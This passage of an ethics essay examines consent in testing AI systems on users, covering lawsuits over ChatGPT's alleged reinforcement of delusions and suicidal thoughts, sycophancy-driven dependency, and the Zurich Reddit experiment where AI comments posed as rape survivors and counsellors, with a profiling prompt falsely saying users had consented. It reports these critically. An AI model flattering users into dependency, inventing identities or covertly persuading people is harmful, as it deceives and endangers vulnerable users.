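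That may have been a reasonable choice for most adults. It also illustrates the dilemma, because by the time OpenAI knew more about the danger of a warm, agreeable chatbot, its users and its business had come to rely on one. Doctors can often wean a patient off a drug gradually, but a company that replaces a model overnight gives people no time to adjust. A developer can fairly call an update reversible in its first week, but that claim is much weaker once someone has confided in a companion every night for a year.

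### What the lawsuits and OpenAI's estimates show

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Fortune (2025) reports on a suit over the death of a bystander, Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his belief that she was a threat to him. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

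Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also allege that it tested too little and used sycophancy to build dependency. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, Mathias Habib. Its director accused OpenAI of treating the public "like guinea pigs".

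These are allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can explain few of the cases, which mostly concern longer use of ChatGPT. HH is better evidence of how OpenAI decided what to release.

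OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, this meant 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

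These figures estimate distress among ChatGPT users, not how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people in any population of 800 million are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot, perhaps because they have nobody else to tell. The estimates include no comparison with similar people who do not use ChatGPT. They also date from after the release of GPT-5, so they do not measure distress among users of GPT-4o.

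Rare events are hard to measure, as OpenAI points out. Suppose 2 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and the company's software finds both but wrongly flags 5 others. The company would report 0.07% when the true share is 0.02%. The software will also miss people who hide their symptoms or never mention them, so the true share could instead be higher than the reported one.

Even if ChatGPT causes only a small share of this distress, it could be harming many people. If it caused 1 in 100 of the possible cases of psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people in a week. OpenAI could investigate this by randomly giving users different versions and comparing their distress as well as their ratings. Its A/B test of HH had a suitable design, but the company measured whether people liked the model, and the group was probably too small to reveal a rare harm.

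### The cost of delay

Testing a product for longer can also hurt people, if the product would have helped them. Suppose that each year the health company's chatbot would save 3 users in 10,000 by sending them to hospital in time, and kill 1 in 10,000 with bad advice. With 100 million users, it would save 30,000 people and kill 10,000 a year, so holding it back for six months would lead to a net 10,000 more deaths. The people it would have saved never find out, so they cannot sue or talk to a journalist, and lawsuits and press reports therefore understate the harm from delay.

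Drug regulators take the harm of delay seriously. The FDA often approves drugs for life-threatening diseases after smaller trials, especially when patients have no satisfactory alternative, even though this leaves more uncertainty about side effects. It may also accept more uncertainty when a drug offers a unique and important benefit. It generally accepts less uncertainty about a product's risks when the product has fewer demonstrated benefits.

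OpenAI's later safety work is the best evidence that delay can harm AI users too. Its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards by an estimated 65% to 80% in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. In a separate comparison, clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These results describe what the model wrote, and nobody has shown how many users benefited. But if the improvement was real, delaying the update by six months would have left people in crisis with worse answers.

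The case for releasing HH urgently was much weaker. Users already had GG, so they would have lost little if OpenAI had waited a few weeks to investigate the testers' doubts. OpenAI might have lost more, since Turley described the competition that autumn as the greatest the company had ever faced.

The size of the benefit also depends on which use of AI a company would delay. Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, accepts that AI will help to cure cancer and make people more productive. "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old," he said in Tech Justice Law's announcement. Teenagers do benefit from ChatGPT, including from the help with schoolwork that Adam Raine first wanted, but withholding a chatbot that flatters them and acts as a confidant would not have slowed cancer research.

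## Judging whether users could give valid consent

An AI company can answer many complaints about its tests and releases by saying that its users agreed. They chose the product, ticked a box to accept the terms of service, and can stop whenever they like. That agreement meets medicine's standard of informed consent if it has all the parts of valid consent: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the right to withdraw.

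Most adults have the capacity to decide whether to use a chatbot, but a ticked box does not show whether the user was 15 or having a mental breakdown. The other requirements for valid consent raise more problems.

### How many people read the terms

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) studied what people do with online terms by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its privacy policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read, and its terms of service another 15. Most students (74%) skipped the policy by choosing a "quick join" option, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All the students saw the terms of service, for an average of 51 seconds, and 93% accepted them. The researchers had added clauses saying that NameDrop would share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and would take users'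 first-born children as payment, but 98% of the students missed them.

The same researchers, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), then tested 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*. This time the terms required users to hand over a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted. The participants believed they were evaluating a new site and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than real customers.

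Real customers seem no more careful, though. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. People report reading more than this. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, only 40% said they never read privacy policies (PetaPixel, *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign*, 2026).

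Many terms and privacy policies are too long to reasonably expect users to read them. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured those of 70 digital services and found that 57 would take an hour or more to read. Those of TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, would take over ten hours. *Demo* (2025), a paper on software that answers questions about terms of service, cites an estimate that Americans would need 201 hours a year, or more than half an hour a day, to read every policy they came across online.

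Judging whether users could give valid consent is no easier with chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examines six American developers. All six spread their rules on chat data over several documents and train their models on users' chats by default. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises interviews and surveys in which some users thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine, and many misjudged what opting out of training or deleting their data would do.

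None of this makes the terms legally void. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, observes that everyone accepts that people do not read fine print, yet assumes that courts will enforce it. Courts have a practical reason to bind people to contracts they have not read, because otherwise a buyer could escape any bill by refusing to read the terms. That reason supports making a user pay for her subscription, but it does not show that she accepted a risk to her health.

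### Is it enough to have told them?

The company could reply that it told users everything and that they chose not to look. The philosopher Tom Dougherty's 2020 paper *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* discusses the same problem in medicine, where patients and research subjects regularly misunderstand what doctors tell them. If valid consent required full understanding, much ordinary medical practice would be malpractice. Some philosophers conclude that a patient needs to understand only roughly what the doctor will do, as long as the doctor has taken reasonable steps to explain the rest.

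Dougherty's own view lies in between. Anyone who asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide. If a surgeon does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the patient would have refused had he known, the surgeon cannot rely on his signature. But if the surgeon explains a fact properly and the patient chooses not to listen, the patient is often responsible for his own ignorance, and his consent stands. Dougherty also applies this to terms and conditions "of reasonable length".

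Dougherty adds that a person must understand some things for their consent to be valid, however hard the other party has tried to explain them. He imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving him now carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could free him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill him first. The two share no language, so the medic can only gesture that she wants to move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. She has done all she can to explain, but Dougherty thinks that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee knows neither the risk nor the alternatives, and that she must instead do whatever is best for him.

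On this account, the usual terms of service don't secure valid consent, because an hour of legal text is not a reasonable way to inform users. A short warning would be better, and for minor matters, a user who clicked past it would be responsible for missing it. For a major risk, even a good warning may not be enough. The health company should make sure its users know that the chatbot can miss a heart attack, perhaps by asking them a question about it, before it treats their agreement as consent to that risk.

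I would not expect every philosopher to accept this.

Faden and Beauchamp, for example, think a person consents to an action only if she understands its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, whether she learned about them from the researcher or somewhere else. By that standard, even fewer users have consented.

### Could the user have refused?

Nobody has to use a consumer chatbot yet. In February 2026, 49% of American adults used one, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Refusing may become harder as more service providers assume that everyone has a chatbot.

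People largely lose the choice when somebody else makes it for them. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, asked whether people could consent to the risks of engineered nanomaterials, tiny particles that manufacturers put in products from sports equipment to shoe polish. They compared relationships by how much the person at risk depends on the other party, how close the two are, and how far their interests overlap. Employees depend on their employer for their safety and their job, so they can seldom refuse freely. Long service can make this worse, because people accept risks out of loyalty.

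Customers are freer than patients, but the manufacturer is too distant to notice whether they have understood a warning. Doctors have to mention other treatments, whereas nobody expects a manufacturer to recommend a rival's safer product. A companion chatbot combines the drawbacks of both relationships, because the company is as distant as any manufacturer, yet users may confide in its product more than in anyone else.

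That closeness can also affect her judgement. Dougherty describes a doctor who sedates a nervous patient, making the patient less worried about the risks of an operation and so willing to have it. The consent is invalid because the doctor weakened the patient's ability to decide. A similar objection would apply to a company whose chatbot had flattered someone for months and then invited her to join a trial.

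Dougherty points out that coercion by a third party can invalidate consent even when the person receiving the consent could not have prevented the coercion. If a manager threatens to dismiss staff who will not use an AI developer's new software, their clicking "I agree" does not give the developer valid consent, even if the pressure is the employer's fault.

The same difficulty arises in schools and public offices. If a school marks essays with AI, a pupil cannot choose another marker, and her parents could refuse only by moving her to another school. If a government uses AI to assess claims for disability benefits, a claimant cannot apply elsewhere. Their consent would be meaningful only if they could refuse and have a person mark the essay or assess the claim just as quickly, without the refusal being held against them.

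### When leaving costs too much

People who freely join a test may not be free to leave it. Mollen examines this through live-in laboratories, homes that researchers build to test technology on the residents. In the PlaceLab, a flat full of sensors that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built in 2004, volunteers stayed for a few weeks at most and then went home. By contrast, residents of three experimental houses on the campus of Delft University of Technology live there for up to two years, while researchers test things like heating, insulation and smart-home devices.

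A resident in Delft who changes her mind about the research has to move. If the researchers had installed their equipment in her own house, they could take it away instead. Mollen cites an estimate that moving house in Britain cost about £7,000 on average in 2020, and research linking moves to poorer mental health. If she lives with a partner who wants to stay, one of them must give way.

Under research codes, subjects may withdraw without penalty. A penalty normally means a deliberate punishment, and nobody in Delft intends one. Mollen therefore compares the resident's position after withdrawing with her position before she joined. If withdrawing itself leaves her worse off, he counts the loss as a penalty. The prospect of that loss also pressures her to stay, whether or not anyone meant it to.

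She would have to move out within two years anyway, so withdrawing would only make her move sooner. This weakens the argument, but finding a home at short notice is harder than planning a move, especially for someone with little money.

Most chatbot users are more like visitors to the PlaceLab. Someone who has tried a chatbot for a week can go back to her old habits without being worse off. But someone who has come to rely on an AI companion and let her friendships lapse would end up lonelier than when she began, which counts as a penalty for leaving under Mollen's test. A small firm that has dismissed its bookkeeper and handed the accounts to an AI agent is in much the same position.

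Mollen suggests either covering the costs of leaving or, as he prefers, using only temporary residents who have another home. An AI company could similarly help users move their records elsewhere and reduce their use gradually, or it could keep its tests short and leave the old version available. However, short tests miss harms that develop slowly.

Users cannot always withdraw their data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) note in *Can AI be Consentful?* that once a model has learned from someone's data, removing its influence may require retraining the whole model, and even that may not remove every trace. A company that trains on users' chats should tell them, before they start typing, that leaving later will not fully undo the training.

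### When the company does not know the risks either

A company often does not know what a new model will do to people. Spruit and colleagues argue that a lack of solid scientific knowledge about nanomaterials does not rule out informed consent to them, since people volunteer for drug trials under even greater uncertainty. They argue that consent requires an open discussion of possible side effects and of how little anyone knows.

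The first trial of a drug in humans is the clearest case. The researchers cannot list the side effects, so they tell volunteers that some risks are unknown. The Common Rule requires them, where appropriate, to warn subjects of risks that are "currently unforeseeable". They can also tell a volunteer what happened to animals given the drug, how they chose the dose, how long the trial will last and who will be watching her. This gives her some idea of how likely and how serious any harm could be, even though she does not know what might go wrong. Dougherty thinks such an idea can be enough for valid consent when a patient cannot follow the details of an operation's side effects and wants to go ahead anyway.

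A notice saying that a new chatbot "may have unexpected effects" gives the user no such idea, since that is true of every new product. She would learn much more if the company said that it had tried the chatbot on 20,000 people for two weeks, had found no increase in dangerous medical advice, and had not measured whether anyone became lonelier. This would answer the nanomaterials objection for many products, but not for a model whose makers could not put a limit on the possible damage.

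Companies should also not be excused for ignorance they could have avoided. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, before anyone knows that radioactivity is dangerous, with one who does so in 2000 and doesn't mention the danger. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher should have told him about it. The duty to disclose covers whatever the researcher can reasonably be expected to know.

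OpenAI's position when it released the flattering GPT-4o update was somewhere between the two. OpenAI had not tested for flattery, but a competitor already did, so OpenAI can't use the same excuse as the researcher in 1900.

### Agreeing in advance to future versions

People who give blood samples to a research collection often agree to future studies that nobody has planned yet. This is called broad consent, and the Common Rule permits it for stored samples and data. Critics doubt that anyone can be informed about a study that does not exist yet. Defenders answer that a donor can know what kinds of research the collection allows, who will approve each study and what limits apply. They argue that the donor can use this information to decide whether to trust the arrangement.

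Two of Dougherty's examples support the defenders' view. In one, a nurse tells a patient that a doctor will take cells from his stomach. He thinks she is mistaken and the doctor will only take photographs, but says he is happy with either. His belief is false, but his consent is valid because it covers both procedures. The same reasoning applies to a user who agrees to a blind comparison of two chatbots.

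In the other example, Cameron agrees to let Taylor surprise him. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can fairly say he never agreed to that, because his consent extends only to the kinds of surprise he had in mind. By the same reasoning, a user who agrees to "updates and improvements" has probably agreed to faster replies and fewer mistakes, but she has not agreed to a version that pleads with her to stay online, even if a lawyer could argue that the phrase covers it.

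Pistilli and Trevelin think that consent loses validity as a model moves away from what people agreed to. They focus mainly on people whose data go into training, such as a voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks and whose synthetic voice could later be used in political endorsements. But their point also applies to users, because a company can replace a model overnight and keep the same name.

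A company can also change how it uses the conversations. In October 2025 Meta confirmed that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise content and advertising, with no way to opt out, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*. Users who objected could only stop using the assistant. An ethics committee can judge which uses of a collection of blood samples the donors' broad consent covers, but a company that relies on broad consent usually decides for itself what its users have agreed to.

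### Asking better and less often

There is some evidence that people care about being asked for consent. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey in which people rated the acceptability of hypothetical uses of chatbot data. Of the conditions the researchers varied, only informed consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made the uses more acceptable. The survey was about privacy, so people might feel differently about tests of a chatbot's behaviour.

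Asking users for consent more often could easily make them less likely to read the terms. In the NameDrop study, people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read terms both when they signed up and when the terms changed, a pattern called consent fatigue. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), users probably leave updates to chatbot terms unread too. Bigger links will not solve the problem, since Marotta-Wurgler (2012) found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it.

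People are more likely to read short texts. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment in which almost 80% of people who got only a link to a policy ticked the box without opening it. Others saw the 451-word policy itself and spent close to a minute on it, which is long enough to read about half. A company that wants people to know one important thing should put it at the top.

If 20 services each sent a two-minute notice every month, reading them all would take eight hours a year. This is far less than 201 hours, but most people would probably still start clicking through without reading. Companies should ask for consent only to changes that could seriously hurt someone or that alter what the product tries to get people to do, and list the rest on a page for anyone interested.

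For riskier changes, a company could recruit an opt-in test group of adults. They would join after reading a page about what the company had and had not tested, and they could return to the old version at any time by leaving the group. The company could still randomly assign them to different versions, but the test might miss harms to people who would never have joined.

People who decline a change also need a version they can keep using for a time, or refusing would mean giving up the product. Keeping a stable version costs money, and sometimes the old version is more dangerous. GPT-5 gave better answers than GPT-4o to people in distress, so a right to keep GPT-4o indefinitely would have left some of them worse off. Refusing a new version does not give anyone a permanent claim to the old one. A company could reasonably offer the old version for a few months to give people time to adjust,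 and withdraw it sooner if it was doing serious harm.

### Where valid consent is possible

| Use of AI | Main obstacle | Can the people affected give valid consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Short test of a consumer chatbot on adult volunteers | They do not read long terms | Yes, with a short notice and the old version to return to |
| Medical chatbot that people choose to use at home | They may not realise that it can miss an emergency | Yes, if the company checks that they know this |
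| Companion chatbot, new adult user | She may not know that it is designed to hold her attention | Yes, if the company says so plainly |
| Companion chatbot, user who depends on it | Leaving is painful, and the chatbot may have affected her judgement | Doubtful |
| Software that an employer or school requires | Refusing may cost them a job or a school place | Only if there is an equally good alternative |
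| Software that screens benefit claims or emergency patients | There is nowhere else to go, and some patients cannot decide | Rarely |
| Model whose makers cannot say how bad the harm might be | Nobody can judge even the rough size of the risk | Perhaps for a risk to oneself, but not for a risk to others |

The same software can appear in more than one row. An adult can consent to using the health company's chatbot if she downloads it at home, knows that it can miss a heart attack and has a doctor she could ring instead. But if the town's only emergency department uses the chatbot to decide who sees a doctor first, a patient with chest pain cannot give valid consent by pressing "accept" on a tablet in the waiting room.

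## Deciding when it is permissible to go ahead without consent

Medical researchers may study an unconscious patient without his consent, and they may read thousands of old case notes without writing to everyone in them. An AI company bound by the medical rule on consent could claim the same exceptions, but it would also have to meet their conditions, which depend on why researchers cannot ask for consent.

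### The general waiver

In the United States an IRB may grant a waiver of consent if it finds, and puts on record, that a study meets five criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019):

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use private information or biological samples that identify people, they could not practicably use anonymous ones instead.
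4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects more information afterwards.

Suppose a hospital wants to learn from 50,000 old records whether patients on a certain blood thinner fall more often. Nobody receives a new drug, and the hospital can keep the risk of a leak small. Many of the patients have moved or died, so a study of only those who answered a letter asking for consent might give the wrong result. The researchers need names only to match the hospital's records with the pharmacies'. No patient loses care, and a notice on the hospital's website can explain the study later.

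To get a waiver, researchers must show that the study could not "practicably" be done without one. Committees usually take this to mean that asking for consent would get in the way of the research itself, not just take time and money. A fear that people will refuse can't be enough either, or researchers could most easily get waivers for the studies that people most object to. The fourth criterion makes sense only if it refers to rights other than the right to be asked, such as privacy, because otherwise no waiver could meet it.

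A separate provision allows consent to be waived in studies of public benefits and services, if state or local officials run or approve the study. The study must be impracticable without the waiver, but its risk need not be minimal. A state that tested AI on disability claims might therefore qualify, even though a wrong decision could leave a claimant with no income. The IRB would still weigh the risks and benefits, but that is weak protection for people who cannot apply anywhere else.

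The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which many countries follow, allow a waiver if the study would not be feasible or practicable without one, poses no more than minimal risk and has important social value. The American waiver criteria are similar but do not mention social value. The Declaration of Helsinki is narrower than either. Except in research on people who cannot consent, it lets a committee waive consent only for research on stored samples and data.

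### Emergencies

Someone whose heart has stopped cannot consent, and doctors have no time to ask the family. Since 1996 the FDA has allowed trials on such patients even when the risk is more than minimal. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer the patient some prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must also show that the treatment being tested has to begin before they could reach a relative.

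In return, the researchers must consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place, announce the trial publicly beforehand and publish the results. An independent committee monitors the data. The researchers must keep trying to reach the family, who can object, and must tell the patient as soon as possible that he is in a trial and may leave it.

Consultation is weaker than collective approval because residents can raise objections, but the ethics committee decides. Few residents may even hear about the trial. When American hospitals tested a blood substitute called PolyHeme on trauma patients in the 2000s, people who didn't want to take part could ask for a wristband saying so, but this helped only those who knew about the option. Critics also objected that patients kept receiving PolyHeme in hospital, where donated blood was available and the existing treatment was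 now satisfactory.

The same objection would apply if the health company used this exception to test its chatbot on patients arriving at an emergency department, because nurses already sort patients reasonably well and many of the patients can talk. The exception would be easier to justify for an AI system that guided the treatment of unconscious stroke patients, provided that existing care was poor.

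### Trials on whole hospitals or villages

Some measures work only if everyone in a place receives them. To test these, researchers run cluster trials, in which they randomise whole hospitals, schools or villages instead of individuals. One American trial, published in 2013, covered more than 74,000 patients under a waiver of consent. It assigned 43 hospitals to different ways of preventing infection in their intensive care units. Washing every patient with an antiseptic and treating every patient's nose with an ointment reduced bloodstream infections by 44%.

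In cluster trials, which randomise whole groups such as hospitals or villages, researchers still need each subject's consent unless a committee waives it, according to the Ottawa Statement of 2012, the main international guidance on such trials. The committee may waive consent only if the study would otherwise be infeasible and the risk is minimal. A hospital director or village leader can let the group join the trial but cannot consent on behalf of the people in it. Even when researchers can't ask people to consent to the measure being tested, they can often ask for consent before interviewing them or collecting their data.

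A hospital group could use this design to compare two AI systems that schedule appointments. It would be harder to justify for systems that decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, since a mistake could kill someone.

### Deception and debriefing

Psychologists sometimes mislead subjects because the truth would change how they behave. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows this only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. They may not deceive subjects about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the subject finishes, and let subjects withdraw their data.

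A study that deceives people doesn't always need a full waiver of consent. In *authorised deception*, researchers warn volunteers that they will not learn the study's true purpose until later, and the volunteers agree to that. Studies of AI persuasion can work in a similar way. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people agreed to take part and learned afterwards whether a person or an AI had been trying to persuade them. The people persuaded in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had also consented, although the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

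*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes a covert study that went wrong. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether they would catch it, without first telling them or obtaining proper approval. The case led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science.

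### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes her mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's unsigned summary, reports that it commented on 1,061 posts. The team discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 observations.

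The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models were given only the post. In the second, another model also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model it had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay.

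Some of the winning replies claimed invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Others claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. In 42.9% the AI claimed an identity for itself, and in 46.1% it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some group.

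The AI's comments won deltas 17% of the time in the first condition, 18% in the second, which used personal details, and 9% in the third. Ordinary users' comments won them about 3% of the time, so the team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That conclusion is probably too simple, because a delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and more than half of the posts had dropped out of the analysis. The results also don't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the invented identities, and a human commenter who posed as a rape survivor might also have won more deltas.

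The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. But *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university told 404 Media such advice is not legally binding. The team went ahead without telling the users and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, yet it says in its summary that the committee approved the study. The moderators also complained that the team had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without returning to the committee.

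The instructions to the profiling model falsely claimed that the users "have provided informed consent" and said it did not need to consider ethics or privacy.

The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and they told the forum on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the study, saying that its risks were minimal and its insights too important to suppress. Within days the team had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team also apologised to the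 forum's users.

The ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them. The university promised a detailed investigation. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced how the investigation or the legal demands ended.

### Would Zurich have qualified for a waiver?

American rules did not apply to the Zurich team, but they are a useful test of its defence. The team argued that it had to keep users unaware because experiments with consent cannot show how people behave "when unaware of persuasive attempts" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Propagandists will not ask permission, so a study of volunteers may be a poor guide to how well propaganda will work. The team also said that a researcher had checked every comment for harm, and that its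 accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averaged 7,000.

Many of the comments probably met the minimal-risk standard. Someone who posts an opinion about teachers' pay on a debating forum expects strangers to disagree with her, and some of those strangers will be lying about who they are. The invented survivors are harder to excuse. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen it as a committee member. The researchers did not need to foresee it, because they read each comment before it was posted.

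The team's best argument is that getting consent was impracticable, because warning each poster would have spoiled a test of covert persuasion. But the team could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting the users. The moderators have helped other researchers, and Hurst thinks researchers need a community's permission much as they need a school's before studying its pupils. The moderators say they would have refused, which would have stopped the study, but it was still practicable to ask them.

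The team could also have used less intrusive methods. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users who had not consented. The same approach would have answered only part of the team's question, because a copy cannot show whether the original poster would have changed her mind.

The profiling is a problem under the third and fourth criteria. A test of personalised persuasion needs personal details, but the team could have recruited people willing to supply them. Instead it inferred the ethnicity and politics of people who had not agreed to it. The personalised comments received deltas only about one percentage point more often than the generic ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

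Debriefing also fell short. The team told the moderators, who told the whole forum almost six weeks later. A proper debriefing would have reached the people whose views the AI had tried to change, told each one which comments were fake, and let them remove their data. A woman who had confided in a supposed fellow survivor needed to know that the survivor was fake more than the forum's other four million users did.

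The failures could also harm people outside the sample. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell lab that studies online communities, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could function if they didn't. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the challenges of AI.

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception. But under both American and international guidance, a study's social value cannot make up for a risk that is more than minimal. The invented identities also made Zurich's results less valuable, because they made it harder to tell what had persuaded people.

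### A persuasion study that asked first

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also exposed people to AI-written falsehoods, but with their consent. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. The consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI. An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had deemed the studies exempt, but the researchers asked for consent anyway.

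In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for them, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them. OpenAI's standard version was almost as effective at promoting them. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points and left its ability to debunk them roughly unchanged.

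The researchers then debriefed everyone whose belief the AI had strengthened. These participants read that the AI might have invented evidence, confirmed that they understood this, and then talked to a fresh copy of the AI, which could see the earlier conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Participants gave these ratings straight after the correction, so nobody knows whether the drop lasted. Still, the researchers measured whether their debriefing worked, while the Zurich team could not be sure that its subjects had read theirs.

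The studies could still harm people who had consented to them. Sen and colleagues cite research in which just asking people about conspiracy theories in a survey raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered another explanation beside each theory. The conspiracy researchers also took care not to harm bystanders. To test whether the AI would make people spread conspiracies, they had participants write mock posts and say how likely they would be to share them.

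These experiments show that an AI can mislead people who recognise it as an AI, in a short conversation about a subject they have chosen. They do not answer the Zurich team's question, because they do not show what happens when an AI passes for a person, or when someone comes across it while thinking about something else. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the striking results in such studies have not carried over to the real world.

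*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. This is some evidence that the Zurich team was right that open experiments can be misleading, although here the open conversation exaggerated the danger.

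But Kalla's result also weakens the team's claim that it had to study people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers can recruit people to try a chatbot for two months, warn them that they will learn the full purpose only at the end, and observe what happens in ordinary use. This would not fully reproduce a forum with many hidden AI accounts, because volunteers who expect some concealment may be more careful, but medical trials also have to rely on volunteers.

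### A decision tree for social challenge studies

In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues use the name *social challenge studies* for research that deliberately exposes people to risks such as deception, misinformation or loss of privacy. They offer two decision trees for planning it, which come down roughly to these questions:

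1. Does the study deliberately expose people to a risk? If so, the researchers must justify it and show that no other method would give equivalent knowledge.
2. Can they ask each person for consent? If they can, they should.
3. If not, can they get permission from the group, for instance from moderators, or give public notice with a way to opt out? Otherwise they need a waiver from an independent committee.
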